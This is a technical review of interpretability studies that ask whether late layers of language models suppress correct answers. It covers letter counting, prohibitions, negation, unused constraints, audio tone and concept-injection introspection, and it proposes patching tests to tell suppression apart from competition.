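Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts per model to find where a wrong count gains probability relative to the right one. They tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-last layer's MLP, 9 at the final layer's attention heads and 8 at the final layer's MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the widening (about 7.5 points) came from the final MLP. The researchers count these increases as suppression of the right answer.

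However, this analysis used only prompts that the model answered wrongly. The gap must end above zero on every such prompt, because the model's answer is the token with the highest probability. If the lens assigns little probability to any of the numbers in earlier layers, the gap starts near zero and must widen in some later layer, whatever the mechanism.

The gap also widens under competition, when the wrong number's logit rises and the right one's stays the same. Some of the paper's evidence suggests competition. The paper reports that Qwen's final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points, and says that the final MLP amplifies the model's default strategy. A component that promotes "1" for every word is not responding to the right count. This would be easy to check by testing whether the same components promote "1" just as strongly when the right answer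 is 1.

The activation patching experiment comes closer to testing for a response. Datta and colleagues paired prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both, such as one about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada". They copied activations from the first run into the second and calculated the recovery score for the first prompt's answer. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which they place in the final layer, had a score of about −0.10 to −0.15. Copying in its output from the first run therefore made that run's right answer less likely, as a suppressing head would.

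This is weak evidence for the larger claim. The researchers kept only pairs in which the first run scored the right count above the average of its two main rivals, so the test largely leaves out the failures it is meant to explain. Changing "apple" to "ada" also changes much more than the number of a's.

Their averaging method can also make an effect look larger. They weighted each score by its absolute size so that many near-zero scores would not hide a few strong ones. If a head scores −0.5 on one prompt and 0.02 on nine others, the ordinary average is about −0.03, but the weighted average is about −0.36.

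The paper describes patching as less precise than the logit lens for isolating suppression. But patching is more precise for determining whether a component responds to the right answer, because the lens can't test what the component would have written if the right answer had been different.

### A patch that could decide the matter

A decisive test would start with a word that the model gets wrong. Suppose it says that "happy" contains one "p" instead of two, and that "puppy" also contains one instead of three. The researcher runs the "happy" prompt but replaces a late component's output with its output from the "puppy" prompt. Both words have the same wrong default answer, so the patch mainly changes the component's response to the right count.

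If the component was suppressing "2", the logit of "2" should now rise relative to that of an unrelated number, such as "7". If the logits of "1" and "2" both stay the same, the component may promote "1" whatever the word. It might also promote "1" only when the right count is some other number. The comparison with "puppy" would miss this, but repeating the patch with "harpy", which has one "p", would help to detect it. As a control, the researcher can use the output from the prompt about "hippo", which also has two p's and should leave the result unchanged.

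A restoration test could show how much of the failure comes from the count not reaching the last position. The researcher would strengthen the direction for "2" in small steps just before the late components. If the model soon answers "2", too little of the signal was arriving. If the late components push against "2" more strongly as the signal grows, that would be good evidence of suppression.

Datta and colleagues found similar lens curves in larger and instruction-tuned models and argue that the failure is structural. Their results make it more likely that the pattern recurs across models, but testing more models doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the measurement.

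### When suppression is the right behaviour

In some tasks a model has to suppress its first answer to be correct. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions, each with one obvious answer. Each question had two versions that asked for a single word, and one of them also told the model not to use the obvious answer. The earlier experiments on Llama-2 similarly forbade certain answers.

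The prohibition failed more often when the word was more likely to begin with. When the model gave the word a probability below 0.2 without the prohibition, it used the word in 5 per cent of its answers after being told not to. When the original probability was at least 0.8, it used the word in 44 per cent.

Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's top-choice answer contained the forbidden word, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. For words with an original probability of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered that probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Rana notes that part of this difference follows from the definition, because a word has to remain likely for the question to count as a failure.

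The logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability before layer 22 of the model's 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. From layer 22 on, the MLPs raised the word's logit whether or not the prohibition worked. Attention lowered it in the last three layers. For the most likely words, the last layer contributed the following amounts with the prohibition in place:

| Contribution to the forbidden word's logit | Successes | Failures |
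|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Without the prohibition, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. With it, they differed by about 3.2 logits, of which about 2.8 came from the MLP adding less to the word in successes. Promoting a word less is not necessarily opposing it. Attention fits the definition of suppression better, but its direct contribution differed by only about 0.4 logits between the groups.

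These figures also need to be compared with those for other words. If the last MLP adds 10 to the logits of most plausible answers, adding 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit makes it slightly less likely relative to those answers.

### Patching the prohibition out of the model

Rana then patched 250 of the questions at the position where the model chooses its answer. The sample contained equal numbers of successes and failures, spread evenly over five ranges of original probability. In the run with the prohibition, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with the stream from the run without it. The later layers then continued as usual and could still read the prohibition from earlier tokens. The table gives the average change in the probability of the forbidden word's first token:

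| Patch after layer | 0–17 | 18–19 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failures | Less than 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Patching after layer 27 changed successes the most, by +0.38. This is the last layer, so the patch replaces the model's final state and necessarily reproduces the output of the run without the prohibition. The figure measures how much the prohibition changed the answer, but it doesn't help locate the cause.

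The result for layer 25 is more informative. The state inserted there came from a run without the prohibition, yet the word's probability rose by at most 0.07 of the possible 0.38. The last two layers must have lowered it again, and the prohibition could reach them only through attention to earlier tokens. These two layers can therefore produce at least four-fifths of the effect on their own.

This is good evidence that something in the last two layers responds to the prohibition and makes the word less likely. But when Rana replaced only the attention output of a single layer, the probability changed by at most 0.10. Redundancy could explain the difference, since the state entering the last two layers normally already reflects the prohibition, and each layer may be able to add to the effect. A researcher could test this by replacing the attention outputs of both layers together, then doing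 the same for their MLPs. Tracking the logits of rival words as well would show whether the layers lower the forbidden word's logit or raise those of its rivals.

In failures, inserting the state from the run without the prohibition made the forbidden word less likely. Rana concludes that the prohibition had primed the model: naming the word made the model more likely to produce it. Priming does seem to happen, since the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of all failures, compared with 13 per cent of successes.

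But the negative patching results don't describe the typical failure. About 70 per cent of all failures involved words with an original probability of at least 0.8, while the balanced sample drew only a fifth of its failures from this group. For these words, the first token's average probability was 0.94 without the prohibition and 0.86 with it. Patching after the last layer would therefore raise the probability by about 0.08. In most failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

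Attention patterns did little to distinguish failures from successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes. Rana's results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which all the experiments were rerun. Among other errors, the first version had reused cached activations that earlier patches had altered, so the effects of one patch could carry over into the next.

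### Negation and a familiar wrong answer

Models also have trouble with "not" when there is no instruction to follow. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared the logit of a right answer, such as "dog", with the logit of an answer that would be right without the "not", such as "frog".

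The models preferred the right answer in 92 to 97 per cent of sentences without negation, but in only 45 to 58 per cent of negated ones. Adding "not" still shifted the logits towards the answer that fits the negated sentence in at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which answer the model preferred.

To find what was interfering with the right answer, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention heads so that each token could draw information only from itself and the first token. This largely stops a head from moving information between tokens but leaves the rest of the layer intact. When they applied the restriction from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral-7B. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because they report results for the starting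 layer that worked best for each model on the same sentences.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, restricting a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting a few around layer 17 raised it. Restricting the last layers made little difference. The harmful heads therefore sit just past the middle of the model, well before the final components implicated in the letter-counting study.

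Zhou and colleagues call these "shortcut" heads and think they promote words that often occur with "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contains "not". If so, this is competition, because the heads raise "frog" in response to "amphibian" and would raise it just as much if the model had no representation of the right answer.

The ablation can't establish this by itself, because removing a head that raised "frog" in response to the right answer would also help. But the researchers also tried patching, replacing attention outputs in the negated run with those from the run without negation. Patching identified the useful heads in the middle layers, but only the ablation revealed the shortcut heads. We'd expect this if the shortcut heads write much the same thing in both runs, since swapping similar outputs changes little. Comparing how much each head raises "frog" in the two runs would test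 this more directly.

Other parts of the process do seem to involve suppression, but it helps the right answer. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to attention outputs in the middle layers and had another language model judge the ten tokens each output raised most and the ten it lowered most. In more than 80 per cent of examples, at least one layer raised a token related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30 per cent, at least one layer lowered a token related to the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" in a sentence about places not in Europe. The models therefore seem to build a representation of the alternative more often than they suppress the excluded concept, although this comparison depends on which tokens the lens and the judge could detect.

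The shortcut may form early in training. In OLMo-2, accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply near the start of training, then rose and levelled off. We would expect such a fall if the model learned which words go together before it could combine them with "not".

### A constraint that a model may represent but not use

A model can also miss the right answer without suppressing it or having a strong competing answer, if later layers don't use the information that supports the right one. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied questions with an unstated practical constraint. For example, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there.

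Each of the 100 scenarios had four versions. The first left the constraint unstated. In the second, the constraint no longer applied, so the obvious answer was right. The third stated the constraint openly, and the fourth added a neutral sentence of similar length instead. The second version shows whether a model has understood the constraint or just favours the more cautious answer. Llama-4 was right on 79 per cent of the scenarios with an unstated constraint but only 51 per cent of those where the constraint no longer applied, so much of its apparent success came from caution.

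They then examined two models with public weights, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to distinguish scenarios where the unstated constraint applied from those where it didn't. The probe's accuracy peaked at 94.5 per cent in layer 27 of Qwen3-14B and stayed at or above 92 per cent from layer 25 to layer 36. In GPT-OSS-20B, it peaked at 88 per cent in layer 20. But the strength of the signal the probe read was only weakly related to how much the model favoured the right answer, with rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22.

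This looks like an unread feature, but the probe may have detected something simpler than the constraint. The two versions of a scenario necessarily differ in wording, and if the researchers removed the constraint in similar ways across scenarios, a probe could learn to recognise those edits. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was already at least 85 per cent at layer 4, which seems early for a model to have inferred that washing a car requires bringing it. Testing the probe on scenarios edited in a different way would help to show whether it detects the wording or the constraint.

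For the patching test, Li and colleagues took the state at the last token of the version that stated the constraint. They inserted it at the same position in the other versions, at the layer where the probe had done best. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the 100 scenarios:

| Model and version patched | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
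| Qwen3-14B, constraint unstated | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint unstated | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

A change of 6.38 multiplies the odds of the right answer relative to the wrong one by about 590. The patch in Qwen3-14B therefore had a very large effect when the constraint applied and a much smaller one when it didn't.

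Patching the whole state so late had only a small effect in the version where the constraint had been removed. If the patch had simply transferred a finished answer, it should have pushed the model strongly towards the cautious answer in both versions. The small effect suggests that later layers combined the inserted state with information from the rest of the prompt, which makes it more plausible that the patch carried usable information about the constraint.

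It's less clear that the patch repaired a failure. Qwen3-14B already correctly answered 76 per cent of the scenarios with the unstated constraint, and the average in the table was positive before the patch. Some of the increase may therefore come from raising the model's confidence in answers that were already right. The number of wrong answers that became right would be a better measure of repair.

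The patch also inserted a state from a prompt that stated the constraint. The result shows that later layers can use such a state, but it doesn't show that the model had an equally good representation of the unstated constraint that later layers failed to use. To test for one, a researcher could amplify the probe's direction in the original run, using only the information already there, and check whether the answer improves without making answers worse in the versions where the constraint doesn't apply.

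Li and colleagues regard GPT-OSS-20B as the clearest case of information that is present but not used, because the patch had almost no effect. But they may have measured the answer at the wrong point. GPT-OSS models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so the last token of the prompt may not yet determine the choice. The size of the gap in the donor run would help to decide between these explanations. If the model doesn't favour the right answer at that token even when the prompt states the constraint, a patch there has no advantage to transfer.

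They also acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed where patching one failed. Stating the constraint openly did help GPT-OSS-20B, which was 94 per cent accurate with that statement and 69 per cent accurate with the neutral sentence, so the model can use the information when it is explicit in the text.

Prompting models to reason about the constraint did not make them use it more selectively. Li and colleagues tried prompts that asked ten models for step-by-step reasoning, a list of preconditions or similar checks. Average accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points when the constraint applied, but the difference between accuracy with and without the constraint shifted by 42 to 48 points towards the cautious answer. The models mentioned the constraint in most of their answers, including those where it was irrelevant. Getting information into a model's written reasoning therefore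 doesn't ensure that the model uses it only where it applies.

### Tone of voice in audio models

In a similar case, the unused information is how someone speaks. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four language models that take in speech. Their recordings had the same or nearly the same words but a different tone, so a model had to use the sound to tell a question from a statement or a happy speaker from a sad one.

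They first checked whether the tone reached the language model. In three of the four systems, linear probes could read it from the signal that the audio network passes to the language model. The probes' accuracy was 19 to 35 percentage points higher than in an untrained network of the same design, so the architecture alone can't explain their success. The fourth system, Phi-4-multimodal, passed on the difference between questions and statements but lost much of the information about emotion. In one set of recordings, its audio network represented emotion well in the middle layers and less well by the end. A failure on those recordings could therefore begin in the audio network, before the signal reaches the language model.

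Peng and Nuchged applied the logit lens to the language models' layers to compare words such as "question" and "statement". In eight of the 11 combinations of model and recording set they considered, the late layers ranked the recordings well, with AUROC scores from 0.81 to 1.00.

To measure how much of this reached the answer, they compared three conditions. The model received a transcript alone, the audio, or a transcript with a note describing the tone. The share of the available improvement that the audio achieved was

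share = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone)

If a model identifies 40 per cent of questions from the transcript, 60 per cent from the audio and 90 per cent with the note, the share is 0.4, because the audio adds 20 percentage points to the transcript's result and the note adds 50. In seven of the eight combinations with a clear internal signal, the audio did worse than the note. In one of these, it did no better than the transcript alone.

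A high AUROC doesn't mean the model's internal answer was right, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose every question gets a log-odds of −1 for "question" over "statement", and every statement gets −3. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the model answers "statement" every time. A general preference for "statement", perhaps learned from text, could produce this result without any component opposing the tone.

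The signal for questions and statements was also weaker than the AUROC scores of 0.81 to 0.83 suggest. Peng and Nuchged estimated how many bits a linear probe could extract from the same states. The estimates were 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible 1 for questions and statements, compared with 1.49 to 1.75 out of 2 for the strong emotion cases.

To test whether the signal could affect the answer, the researchers intervened at the answer position in the layer where the lens worked best. One intervention added a direction calculated from the average states for a given tone. The other replaced the state with one from a matching recording that had the opposite tone. Both shifted the answer as expected, and a single change was usually enough to push the model towards the chosen tone.

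Changing a few dozen features from a sparse autoencoder also worked. Some of the most influential emotion features varied with sound properties known to reflect a speaker's agitation, which makes it more likely that they carry information from the voice.

But the effect was a general push towards one answer, and Peng and Nuchged caution that it did not selectively restore right decisions. In the example above, adding 2 to every log-odds would make every answer right, but adding 4 would make the model answer "question" every time, which would misclassify all the statements. Performance on questions and statements was measured by the share of questions identified, so results for statements are needed too.

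These interventions show that the later layers can respond to a signal for tone, but not that a component normally suppresses it, although the paper's abstract refers to a "suppressed prosodic decision". The patches changed the state without removing any component's response to it. They could work whether the model has a fixed preference for one answer, has a signal too weak to overcome the text, or actively suppresses the signal.

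A replacement test could distinguish between these explanations. While the model processes a spoken question, the researcher would replace a later component's output with the output it produces when the same sentence is spoken as a statement. If the component was suppressing the questioning tone, "question" should become more likely. If it was adding the same preference for "statement" in both runs, the answer should stay the same.

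## Is the late drop in introspection signals suppression?

Matched prompts usually differ in more than the feature under study. Concept injection avoids this by adding the feature to the activations without changing the text. The researcher records a model's activations on prompts about a concept, such as bread, and on neutral prompts, and uses the difference as the concept's direction. While the model processes a new text, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the residual stream, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

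*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the method. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and almost never reported one when there was none. Lindsey cautions that the setting is unlike anything in models' training or ordinary use.

Here, a model introspects if it correctly reports that someone changed its activations and the report depends on those activations, not on clues in the text. This definition does not require the model to be conscious or to have a separate faculty for monitoring its own states.

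### A signal that rises and then drops

In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026, later revised), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then switched the injection off and asked about it in a second message, so the model could detect it only through attention to the earlier tokens. They began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's direction.

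With no further explanation, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a text that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The figures rose to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent. These are averages, so they don't show how often the model would answer "yes".

The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model. It appeared around layer 48, well after the injected layers. The gap between injected and ordinary runs was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent in injected runs. The signal then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

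Information about which concept the researchers had injected followed a similar pattern. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts, plus a "no injection" option, and asked for a number. With the explanatory text, the logit lens recovered 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits at layer 62, but less in the final layers. The readout picked "programming" and "truth" in over 95 per cent of the runs where they had been injected, but also in many runs where they had not, and it almost never picked "cats" or "bread".

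### Is the signal specific to the question?

Injection might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked unrelated questions during injected runs. Answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers, by up to 8 points on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that invite a common mistake. The largest shift on the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under several prompts answers shifted more on the questions that invite a mistake than on the introspection question.

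The stability of the answers to the obvious questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probability near zero barely changes even when its logit changes a lot. With the explanatory text, injection multiplied the odds of "yes" on the introspection question by about 80. The same increase in odds would raise a "yes" probability of 0.001 per cent on an obvious question to only about 0.08 per cent.

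The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy* makes this objection and compares logits instead. Across 14 open models, concept injection tended to move the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits towards zero, on factual questions as well as on the introspection question. On average, the gap moved no more for the introspection question than for the factual ones, although individual models differed widely in both directions. On this reading, injection weakens a model's confident "no", and the rise in "yes" is a side effect.

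It is unclear how far this applies to Qwen-32B. A member of the *Latent Introspection* team replied to the post, pointing out that its experiments kept the injection active while the model answered. Two of the team's results also fit the objection poorly. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself. And when the added text was a poetic passage about attention, "yes" started at 47 per cent and injection lowered it, though neither a general push towards "yes" nor a drift towards uncertainty should do so.

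### Three proposed causes

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the late drop. Training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Ordinary text may have taught it that such claims are unlikely, or that AI assistants lack such access. Finally, questions about injection may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

The researchers tested none of the three explanations. The first two concern how training produced the drop, and the third concerns what triggers it, so none of them establishes what the last layers do. Each is compatible with a component that writes against "yes" when the signal is present, and with one that raises "no" on every such question. The researchers say they did not identify the circuits responsible or intervene on them, so they go beyond their evidence when they describe the signal as suppressed.

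A constant push towards "no" could produce a similar curve. Suppose the last layers lower the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 5, with or without an injection:

| Run | "Yes" minus "no" before the last layers | "Yes" minus "no" after them | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 4 | −1 | 98% → 27% |
| Not injected | −1 | −6 | 27% → 0.2% |

The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 71 percentage points to 27, even though nothing has responded to the signal and the injection still adds 5 to the logit difference.

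A push towards the "no injection" option can't fully explain the drop in Qwen-32B. The information about the concept also dropped, and the researchers had removed that option before calculating it. Something in the last layers also changed the probabilities of the nine concepts relative to one another. This could be a general adjustment of the model's predictions, similar to how the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small lowers overconfident ones.

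### The same drop in larger models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a late drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers injected 821 concepts at various layers. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 per cent. Without an injection, Qwen reported none in 30 runs and Llama none in 50.

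Researchers applied the logit lens to injected runs in which the model had denied noticing anything. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in ordinary runs, but it fell in the late layers. On unrelated questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio, which is evidence against the idea that injection pushes the model towards "yes" in general.

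Selecting only denials makes a late drop more likely, much as selecting wrong answers did in the letter-counting study. Comparing how much the last layers change the ratio between all injected runs and ordinary runs would avoid this bias.

Lederman and Mahowald also object to treating a readable concept as a sign of introspection. Injecting "bread" strengthens bread-related activity, so a later readout of "bread" may show only that the injected direction persisted, not that the model recognised it as an injection. Their results suggest that noticing and naming are largely separate. When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Having the model say the concept's name before the question improved naming more than noticing. Naming also became much rarer when the injection stopped before the model began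 to answer.

Some of the apparent detection was also unreliable. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Under strong injection at one of the layers where the introspection question stood out, 29 per cent of coherent answers still contained the claim that Qwen felt as though it had hands.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point about persistence. Their numbered list rules out a simple tendency to say the concept's name, because the correct number changed with each shuffle and the injection was off by then. But later layers could still have matched a lingering trace of "truth" to the word "truth" in the list. The concept was most readable under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance, so in that case it looks like an unread feature for the yes-or-no question.

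### What did the model notice?

A different critique concerns what "yes" means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a stronger sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the answer cannot be inferred from the text alone. Concept injection meets this condition by design. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long would detect many injections without meeting the second condition.

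Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. If a model recognises injections specifically, it should distinguish these trials from trials with a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in both kinds of trial. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a separate answer, Llama was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the usual test can't establish introspection, but they don't claim that the models lack it.

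Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulative prompt, like an injection, changes a model's internal states, so a model that confuses the two may have access to its states without knowing what changed them. They have not tested whether the signal in Qwen-32B distinguishes the two. The groups also disagree about Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found weak detection when they gave no explanatory text, with an average accuracy of 55 per cent over injected and ordinary runs. Adding any text, even mock-Latin filler, raised accuracy to between 79 and 94 per cent, so differences in the prompts could account for much of the disagreement.

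The critique affects which signal researchers can say has faded. If the middle layers carry a signal that means "something is unusual here", a late component that lowers "yes" may counteract that broader signal. To check, a researcher could also plot the logit-lens curve for the manipulative prompts and see whether "yes" rises and falls in the same layers.

### A denial that the signal switches off

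The best causal evidence comes from Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and looked for the components that determined whether the model reported them. Of all the later attention layers and MLPs, the MLP in layer 45 mattered most. It was also the only one that clearly raised detection when they patched its output from an injected run into an ordinary run.

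The researchers studied the MLPs using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP's computation with many features, few of which are active at once. They called the 200 features that contributed most to "no" gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Changing the features that contributed most to "yes" had almost no effect on detection.

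The gates respond to very many earlier features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. These are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each has little effect alone, but when the researchers removed the response of all the carriers that fed the most important gate, that gate's activity roughly doubled.

| Change in Gemma3-27B | Detection rate |
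|---|---|
| Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its average without injection | 39.0% → 24.2% |
| Resetting the gates to their values without injection | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Patching the gates' injected values into ordinary runs | 0% → at most 25.1% |
| Weakening refusal-related directions, with a weaker injection | 10.8% → 63.8% |

In the second row, Macar and colleagues gave the gates the values they have when there is no injection. They call this an ablation, but it is a replacement test, because the gates were not set to zero. Detection fell because the gates went back to promoting "no". The reverse patch, in the third row, was only partly successful, so the gates are not the whole mechanism.

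This is good evidence that the injected signal suppresses the model's denial. The evidence carriers respond to an injection by turning down gate features that promote "no", which changes the answer. Missed injections seem to come from too little of this suppression, since the most important gate tended to stay more active for concepts that the model rarely detected. In this report's terms, that is competition from a default answer, although the paper describes the gates as part of a circuit that "actively suppresses detection".

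Weakening the refusal-related directions also raised the false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The gates behaved much as before in the altered model, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma answered "yes" in about 40 per cent of runs, with or without an injection, and the most important gate showed its usual pattern only weakly. OLMo-3.1-32B could tell the two kinds of run apart only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This supports the idea that post-training creates the default "no". But the same training also seems to create the ability to drop the "no" when there is an injection, so it did more than hide a skill the model already had.

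Pearson-Vogel and colleagues regard the gates as a plausible counterpart to the late drop in Qwen-32B. I see some reason for doubt, because the most important gate is at layer 45 of Gemma's 62. That corresponds to about layer 46 of Qwen's 64, which is close to where the signal appears and far from where it drops. But Gemma's gates extend to layer 61, so some of them could act at the very end.

### Attention heads that control the report

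In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues tested attention heads directly in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt listing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, the models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of runs with an injection, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of runs without one.

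Zou and colleagues searched the middle layers for 32 heads whose outputs most affected whether the model reported any position. They call these heads "gates", but they are different from the gate features that promote "no". Patching the heads' outputs from an injected run into an ordinary run produced more position reports, and the reverse patch produced more answers of "none". One or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position the model named. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in about 38 to 40 per cent of runs and the gate's position in 3 to 5 per cent.

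The models still tended to answer "none" when the gate heads' outputs were set to their ordinary values, even if the router heads supplied a location. Information about an injection can therefore reach a late layer without producing a report, even if no component erases it, because the report also depends on a signal from the gate heads.

The search selected heads that changed the answer, so their measured effect is partly a result of that selection, although it also held for concepts and words not used in the search. The study did not examine MLPs, which mattered most in Gemma3-27B. The router heads are also about half to two-thirds of the way through each model, so they can't directly explain a drop in the last few layers of Qwen-32B.

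### Which explanations remain in Qwen-32B?

Dilution, recoding and erasure after use all fit the drop poorly. Dilution shrinks all the logits in proportion, so it can narrow a lead but not reverse one. If "yes" was ahead of "no" at layer 60 and behind it at the output, a later component must have changed the difference between them. Recoding can't explain the low final probability, since that is the model's actual prediction, though it could mean that the logit lens exaggerated the earlier peak. Erasure after use is unlikely because removing support for "yes" just before the output changes the answer.

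Three possibilities remain. The last layers may respond to the injection signal by lowering "yes" or raising "no", which would be suppression. They may raise "no" on every question of this kind, which would be competition. Or they may lower any answer given too much probability, whatever the subject. This would still be suppression of a prediction, but it would not be specific to introspection.

To distinguish suppression from compression, a researcher would run the same text with and without the injection. The researcher would then replace the attention and MLP outputs of the last three layers in the injected run with those from the uninjected run, at the position where the model answers. The state entering those layers would still carry the injection signal.

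This replacement separates competition from the other two possibilities, but telling those two apart requires a second intervention. In the run without the injection, the researcher would strengthen the output direction for "yes" just before the last three layers until "yes" had the same logit-lens lead as in the injected run, then run those layers normally.

| What the last layers do | Replacing their outputs in the injected run | Raising "yes" in the run without injection |
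|---|---|---|
| Oppose the injection signal | "Yes" gains on "no" | Little extra opposition to "yes" |
| Correct any overconfident answer | "Yes" gains on "no" | About as much opposition as in the injected run |
| Raise "no" by default | No change | No extra opposition to "yes" |

The researcher should replace the outputs one at a time and then together, tracking the logits of "yes" and "no" separately. As a control, the replacements should also be made with outputs from a second injected run, which uses another version of the same concept's direction and has an equally strong signal. These replacements should leave the answer nearly unchanged. The model and the code for the original experiment are public, so others could run this test.
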